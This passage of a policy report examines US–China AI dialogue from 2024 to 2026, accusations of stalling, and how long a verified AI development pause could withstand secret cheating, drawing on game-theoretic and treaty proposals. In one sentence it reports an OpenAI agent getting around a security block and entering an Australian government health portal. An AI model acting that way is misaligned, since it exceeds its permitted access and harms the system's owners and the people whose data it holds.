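| Preparing in secret and then leaving | Long notice periods, backed by readiness and inspection | Gets a smaller head start | Moderate: notice worked for battleships, but North Korea got around it |

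## The US–China talks on AI and the charges of stalling

Negotiators can use terms like these only once governments have decided to limit something. The United States and China have talked about artificial intelligence on and off since 2024, but neither has accepted a limit on how far or how fast it develops the technology. People in each country still accuse the other of using AI safety to gain an advantage.

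### From Geneva to Washington

After meeting in San Francisco in 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss the technology's risks and global governance, according to the Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (央视新闻, 2026). That November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

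Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China at Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent leading technical experts to the Geneva meeting, where they outlined the greatest shared risks. He says Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about American controls on exports of AI chips. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, also says that China sent foreign ministry officials without technical backgrounds.

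The two governments held no second meeting under Biden. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume talks but signed nothing on AI. By mid-September, chips that the United States had licensed for sale to China had still not shipped, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). It is unclear why four months passed before officials discussed AI again. Either side could have been stalling, or both could have put tariffs first.

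McGuire says China had long wanted an AI dialogue. By September the Americans were asking for one too. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". On 20 September American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the exchange the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. The ministry did not say who took part or what they discussed.

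Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments agreed to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

### What is known about the November round

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations at a technical level, "but we don't have anything to announce on it", as quoted in IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

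Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump promised fellow leaders there that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026). *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

Five days later, the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网) still reported in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next round was due in November. It is unclear whether that round took place and, if so, what it produced. Even a missed date would be weak evidence of stalling, because the two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami and could have discussed AI there instead.

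It is also unclear whether the incident channel is running. In early October, Chinese television quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, an American think tank, as saying he understood that it already was. In November, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. The two sides' public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

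It is also unclear which incidents would require a warning. CCTV News (央视新闻) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data got around a security block and entered an Australian government health portal. Nothing published about the channel settles whether Washington would have to warn Beijing when an American model breaks into a third country's system.

### Does China want safety or chips?

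McGuire argues that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". In this view, Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, so they treat safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up. McGuire adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

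Before the May summit, McGuire wrote that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. McGuire also says that AI models double in capability every four months. If so, US models would be four times as capable as China's, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable.

McGuire accuses China of bad faith but not quite of stalling, since in his account China wants chips from the talks, not time. Asking for chips is weak evidence of bad faith by itself, because a government that sincerely wanted to cooperate on safety would probably still object to controls aimed at its own industry.

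China's decision to send diplomats instead of engineers is also weak evidence of insincerity. The R Street Institute criticizes the Trump administration on the same grounds for putting the Treasury in charge, saying the department "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". If the choice of delegates shows insincerity, it does so for both governments. Rubio's remark about technical-level conversations suggests that some specialists were involved by November.

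The export controls provide a better test. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Shenzhen meeting took place amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect the same day requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Three days earlier, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman objected to closed and exclusive groups when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, according to 曾 (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

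If China hoped the talks would protect it from new controls, as Iran once hoped to avoid sanctions, the talks failed. China had nevertheless agreed in September to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel, without any announced relaxation of the controls. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of McGuire's charge, that China attends only to get chips, because China gives up little by talking and may still hope for relief later. Holding the AI exchange within trade talks also makes it easier to bargain over chips, which McGuire had warned against.

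China could equally complain that the United States tightened controls while discussing shared risks, though the United States had not promised to stop tightening them. Bessent said openly that the two countries would compete and cooperate at the same time.

### A plan to talk while the lead grows

McGuire recommends that Washington keep export controls out of the dialogue and tighten them, which could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries. Until then, McGuire says, Trump should aim to create the conditions for an agreement rather than reach one.

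This plan comes close to stalling, because the United States would gain from each month of talks without an agreement. McGuire proposes it openly and wants an agreement eventually, so the plan is not deceptive. But a Chinese official who read it could reasonably suspect the Americans of stalling.

The plan may also make China less willing to accept limits on AI. Pakistan blocked talks on bomb material because it thought a ban would lock in India's advantage, and China could object for the same reason if it were two years behind. With that lead, the United States would also have less reason to restrain itself. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement now, but he expects China to comply later for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. The article does not explain how the models would detect it.

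McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders have never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons before the crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months of it. The crisis probably helped, but the two countries had nearly agreed on a test ban in the spring of 1960, so they could come close to agreement without the fear of a recent disaster.

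### Do American calls to slow down protect a lead?

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, makes the opposite accusation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had expressed similar views. US House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China.

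The Chinese experts quoted in the article thought both camps wanted to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down".

This charge is about what American companies and politicians said in public. The American government had not proposed a slowdown to China, so the charge cannot show that the government was negotiating in bad faith.

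The charge is stronger against Amodei, who also urged Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese labs from copying American models. Slowing down at home while holding China back would help preserve the American lead. But someone who sincerely feared advanced AI might also recommend doing both, because American restraint would achieve less if China carried on. Amodei told CBS News that this was the "toughest dilemma" in the proposal.

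Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends on how it works. Suppose China is eight months behind:

- If both countries stop on the same day, China stays eight months behind.
- If both agree on a ceiling that no model may exceed, China reaches it about eight months after the United States and the lead disappears.
- If only American companies slow down, the gap shrinks.

The Chinese experts' objection is therefore strong against the first arrangement and weak against the other two.

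Ma also predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so it does little to refute Ma's wider point.

Qi and McGuire also describe the gap differently. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed to 2.7 percent. This does not necessarily conflict with McGuire's eight-month figure, because a small difference in test scores can take months to close. McGuire also expected China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

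Delay helps China if Chinese models keep catching up, but it helps the United States if chip controls slow them. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Because the evidence is mixed, each government can believe it will be in a stronger position later, and neither has much reason to hurry.

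### Should they sign anything?

The R Street Institute welcomes dialogue but opposes binding limits. It favours crisis channels, voluntary norms and an effort to identify shared concerns, none of which would slow American development. It worries more about China leaving or cheating on a signed agreement than about China stalling.

R Street cites Japan's exit from the naval treaties, after its rivals had spent years designing fleets to fit the limits, and the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither example shows that the countries that complied lost as much as it suggests, since Japan's rivals had two years' notice and the United States had already decided to give up biological weapons.

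R Street's argument about verification is stronger. R Street says that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", and that outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that was breaking a treaty. If that is right, an AI treaty would have the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention even if the governments had negotiated sincerely. But if Washington rules out all limits in advance, it will not find out which limits and checks Beijing would accept.

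Others wanted the governments to go further. Ten days before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which urged them to discuss the pace of AI development. It also suggested they find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. McGuire would presumably object to sharing research because it could give China access to American technology.

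In the 财新网 commentary, Gilad Abiri proposed narrowing the talks to what developers must do before they release a system. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote that neither country was ready to slow down but the two still had plenty to discuss.

Gewirtz and Sheehan's description fits the governments' conduct best. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent's list for November included testing before release, which is close to Abiri's subject, but it left out the pace of development. China did not take up the idea of a slowdown either. When reporters asked about the American debate over one, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering".

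Guo also said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026). In the same answer, he said that China was willing to keep talking directly to the United States. He was therefore not using the UN as a reason to refuse direct talks, although a government that wanted to postpone limits could benefit from favoring the UN, where talks can last for years.

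### What could settle the charges

Neither government has accepted a limit on developing AI, so neither can be using these talks to evade one. Both have kept building AI openly, which breaks no promise. Early in 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", and that summer Chinese labs released several models nearly as capable as the best American ones. Trump has publicly opposed regulation, so it is hard to argue that he is only pretending to want limits.

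The evidence already shows that the talks did not stop the United States from tightening chip controls. Most of the other charges depend on evidence that does not exist yet or is not public.

| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| China uses safety talks to get technology | Records showing that it made safety cooperation conditional on chips | Detailed Chinese safety commitments while the controls remain |
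| Americans propose slowing down to keep their lead | A proposal that holds China back but exempts important American work | American support for a shared ceiling that lets China catch up |
| Either government is stalling over limits | Internal plans to prolong the talks, or refusal of a short, equal freeze that would cost it little | Acceptance of such a freeze, with checks |
| A treaty would favour whichever side cheated | Trials in which inspectors miss banned work | Trials in which they reliably find it |

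Minutes of the Geneva meeting would help test the first charge by showing whether the Chinese delegates only complained about chips or also responded on safety. No one can test the third charge until one government proposes a limit.

The incident channel may provide evidence sooner. If one government promptly warns the other of a serious incident on its side, that will suggest it takes at least this part of the dialogue seriously. If the other government first learns of the incident from the press, it will have reason for doubt, though a company may have hidden the problem from its own government.

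## How long an AI pause can withstand secret development

While American and Chinese officials talk about AI, companies in both countries keep building it. If the two governments agreed to pause, one of them could keep developing AI in secret, and some kinds of progress might continue legally. Each side would have reason to stay in the pause only while it expected to catch the other cheating in time to respond.

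### What can keep advancing

A ban on training stronger AI models does not by itself stop anyone from installing more of the specialised chips used to train them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, a government that decided to cheat two years into a pause would have 16 times as much computing power as at the start.

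Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates, which imply that the computing needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months and negotiators spend two years discussing a limit on computing, a developer could end up able to train a model within the limit that would have needed eight times the limit when the talks began. The negotiators would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level to keep its effect.

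Much of this progress may come from better training data. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, and they think data quality may matter less in large ones. If the result holds for large models, inspectors may struggle to recognize secret development, because a company that collects and filters text may be doing ordinary business.

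Companies also have unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's internal measurements include an unreleased model that improves on GPT-6.2, its strongest public model. A foreign government that judged OpenAI by its public models would underestimate it, and a pause on releases alone would let the internal work continue.

### The pace in late 2026

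OpenAI published those measurements in November 2026. They cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data covered 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, two months bring about as much improvement as 14 months did before.

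The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would partly explain the sharp fall in loss. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

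Results on other measures are mixed. METR said in December that two broader indices of AI capability had not broken their trend as the loss had, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). As an explanation, METR suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Epoch AI, a research group, had found an acceleration in three of four capability measures, but linked it to developers' earlier shift toward more reinforcement learning and models that reason in writing before they answer.

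Negotiators cannot assume that another year of talks will allow only as much AI progress as the last one did. Faster progress makes it more serious to misjudge which country is gaining, though it does not by itself give the stalling country an advantage, since both may speed up together.

### Why a limit on one measure is not enough

Pachocki (2026) released the OpenAI figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* partly to propose "common limits" for AI companies. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until researchers had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

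A company could keep a promise to limit pretraining and still build much stronger models. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Anthropic also warned that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, which they could then use once the limit was lifted. Iran did something similar in 2003, when it stopped running centrifuges but finished the plant that would supply them.

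The companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that this lowers Anthropic's loss per token, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to the limit than they are. A company that wanted delay could argue about the conversion for months because the technical problem is real.

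### When a pause holds in Gan's model

Gan's model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either can then secretly resume capability work, and the other can restart its own programme if it finds out in time.

The model uses these quantities, whose letters differ from those in the earlier models:

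- C is what a government gains if both pause, before it pays for monitoring.
- T is what it gains if it secretly advances and the other does not respond in time.
- R is what it gains if both race.
- w is the response window, in months.
- m is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that it would expose a secret programme.
- η (eta) is what each government pays per unit of monitoring.

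For the baseline, Gan supposes that a government values survival at 1 point and full control of advanced AI at another 4. It expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 points and pausing costs 0.2. The values are then:

- C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
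- R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

A government that cheats is caught within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If it is caught, the other side restarts and both end up racing, which is worth R. Otherwise the cheater gets T. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if m is at least ξ/w, where

ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]

The symbol ξ (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the baseline it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

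Each government will pay for monitoring only if the pause still leaves it better off than racing. That limits m to (C − R)/η. With η at 27, the limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no more than the governments will pay for:

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

The two sides are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If either country would have less time than that to respond, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

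At the start of the pause, just a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because a government that is benefiting from the pause has a lot to lose. But if it cheated anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about 0.19 units of monitoring, more than three times what either government would pay for.

### Why time works against the pause

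The leader's response window is the time the follower would need to catch up. Gan puts this at 12 months at the start, twice the follower's six-month lag, because the follower slows down as it gets closer. It makes most of its initial progress by picking up ideas from the leader, but as there is less left to copy, it has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both install more chips. A secret programme that starts later therefore runs faster and takes less time to catch up.

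| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, both governments would get less from pausing and paying for enough monitoring than from racing, which is worth 1.0. The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger.

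Gan's result depends heavily on the starting figure of 12 months, which comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If they are right, the window starts below 6.89 months, and the pause cannot hold at the baseline cost of monitoring.

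### What would make it last longer

Halving the cost of monitoring would reduce the critical window to 3.45 months and extend the pause to month 31.8. After that the model no longer applies, because the pause in Gan's example is scheduled to last 36 months and the leader would restart then, before the follower could catch up. Doubling the cost would prevent the pause from starting.

The two countries could also commit to the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's example, this reduces the chance of a catastrophe during the pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. The pause becomes more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and the governments will pay for more monitoring. The pause then holds until month 25.5.

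A slow response shortens the time a pause can hold. If a government needs one month to restart after it discovers cheating, the pause holds only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay only until month 10.9. This gives a cheater a reason to stall after signing, by disputing the evidence or arguing about where an inspected site ends, as Russia did in the 1990s. If the other government waited for the argument to finish, each month of waiting would shorten the useful life of the agreement by about four months. The United States took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union did in 1961, and with a delay that long, Gan's pause could not begin.

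The governments could also stop adding chips. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so a verified cap on chips would stop it from shrinking, though Gan does not work through this case. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause would hold only until month 10.9.

Keeping research secret would help the leader too. If the follower picked up ideas half as fast, it would need 14.9 months to catch up. But inspectors may have to see research to confirm that a country is complying, and whatever they learn could help the follower.

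### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the example's values for illustration and offers no evidence for them. Small changes to them shift the dates substantially. If the leader expected 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the pause and be more tempted to cheat, and support would end at month 10.8.

The threat to respond to cheating can also lose credibility when the risks are more realistic. In the same paper, Gan also simulates a race with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that caught its rival cheating would then rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to race doesn't deter the rival. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The pause can hold from then until month 10.4. In a version where AI is much less dangerous, the pause is worth so little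 that support for it ends almost immediately.

The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive victory. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only building that AI first counts, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The assumption makes more sense if a country could use a temporary lead immediately, for example to attack the other's computer networks.

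The leader might cheat as well. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader's chip stock would also grow during the pause. If a 12-month advance by the leader would be decisive, support for the pause would end earlier, at month 12.4, once this growth is included.

In the model, monitoring never produces a false alarm and costs only money. Real inspections can reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare. Even when the conditions for a pause are met, the two governments may race if each expects the other to cheat.

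Gan's model also begins after the governments have agreed, so it covers a state that signs in bad faith but not one that prolongs negotiations while openly developing AI.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause in a scenario called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause from 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, until 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The countries also make their research transparent.

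These terms would make it harder to hide a large training run in a known data centre, but they would do less against an undeclared site, especially late in the pause. Gan gives a formula for how long a secret programme would need to gain a decisive lead when two countries are equally advanced. If it would need 12 months at the start of the pause and computing power keeps doubling every six months, the formula gives only about 16 days after five years. Deterring a cheater would then take about 13 times as much monitoring as the governments would pay for in the baseline. This is only a rough guide to Plan A, because Gan models a pause at an earlier stage of AI development, but it suggests that a five-year pause would need a cap on chips as well as a count of them.

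A shorter pause might still achieve a good deal. In Gan's simulation, 12 months of joint pause and safety research cut the chance of a catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and 24 months cut it to 7 percent. A third year lowered it only to 2.3 percent. These figures apply only if the danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the second country continues, the chance of a catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

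### A draft treaty that limits training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, have drafted a full agreement. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, but could do smaller ones freely. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

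Governments would locate existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or twice that in a less precise number format. Running at half speed, 16 chips would need two to four years to reach the banned level. But they could reach 10^22 operations in one or two weeks, so a developer could secretly carry out some runs that require approval, or try to link several small clusters for a larger run.

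The draft also restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. These restrictions address the main weakness of a computing limit, which is that developers can do more within it as algorithms and data improve. Scher and colleagues would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Such methods could be slow to expose a violation. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before a senior defector exposed it.

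An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A small council could lower the training limit quickly as algorithms improved. But if both governments had to approve each change, either could delay it, as states have done in Geneva's consensus forums.

### Who decides when a pause ends

A government that wants to escape a pause can also wait for it to run out. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

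This arrangement lets governments sign before they have settled a difficult scientific question. But it gives a member that wants to resume development a reason to reject every proposed condition until the term expires. Finke acknowledges that developers could meanwhile prepare for the end date. One remedy would be to keep the limits in force unless members agreed to relax them, but then a government that benefited from the pause could stall to prevent its end. Finke notes that someone could even cause AI incidents deliberately if the conditions required a period without any.

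Finke would let a member withdraw after four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to rival the leading members. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took around four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider was ready. The notice period is short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. It may be long enough for an outside threat that everyone can see, but it offers little protection against a member that has prepared secretly and gives notice only when its programme is well advanced.

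### Limits built into the chips

Some researchers want to build limits into the hardware. In one version that Finke describes, the members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Members could then respond to a breach much faster, and an accused state could not gain time by disputing the evidence. But a government could also stop a rival's work on a false pretext, as it could with any penalty that a single accuser can trigger. The system would not cover chips without such locks.

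Finke assumes that no such system will be available. Scher and colleagues likewise leave tamper-resistant chip controls for the members to develop, and would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until then.

### What inspectors could check now

Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. McGuire and the R Street Institute doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty. They disagree partly about what inspectors would have to check. Inspectors could count chips in a declared data centre, compare factory records with deliveries, and look for unexplained electricity use. They would find it much harder to establish what a chip is computing, or whether a small group of researchers has found a better algorithm.

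| Proposed term | Delay tactic it answers | What it leaves open | Checks available today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits and chip tracking (Scher and colleagues) | Secretly training large models after signing | Better algorithms and data, small hidden clusters | Chip counts and on-site inspectors, but no proven remote check |
| Research restrictions (Scher and colleagues) | Advancing within the computing limit | Research by small, loyal teams | Interviews and whistleblowers, which may fail |
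| Declared computing and audited clusters (Plan A) | Hiding large runs in known data centres | Undeclared sites, and a shrinking response window | Declarations and audits |
| Five-year term with conditions set later (Finke) | Holding up signature by arguing about exit terms | Blocking the conditions until the term ends | The date is easy to check, but progress on safety is not |
| Four months' notice (Finke) | Leaving suddenly | Preparing in secret before giving notice | Notice is public |
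| Keys or locks on chips | Disputing a breach while the work continues | Older or unlocked chips, and false accusations | Not ready |
| Limits on pretraining loss (Pachocki) | Quietly training stronger base models | Reinforcement learning and arguments over measurement | Companies' own figures, which are hard to compare |

None of these terms would slow development while the governments were negotiating. An interim freeze could, but it would have to start with what inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips and the largest training runs at declared sites. Work on algorithms and data would continue during the freeze, as Iran's centrifuge testing did in 2014. The longer the talks lasted, the more that work would weaken any computing limit the governments eventually signed.
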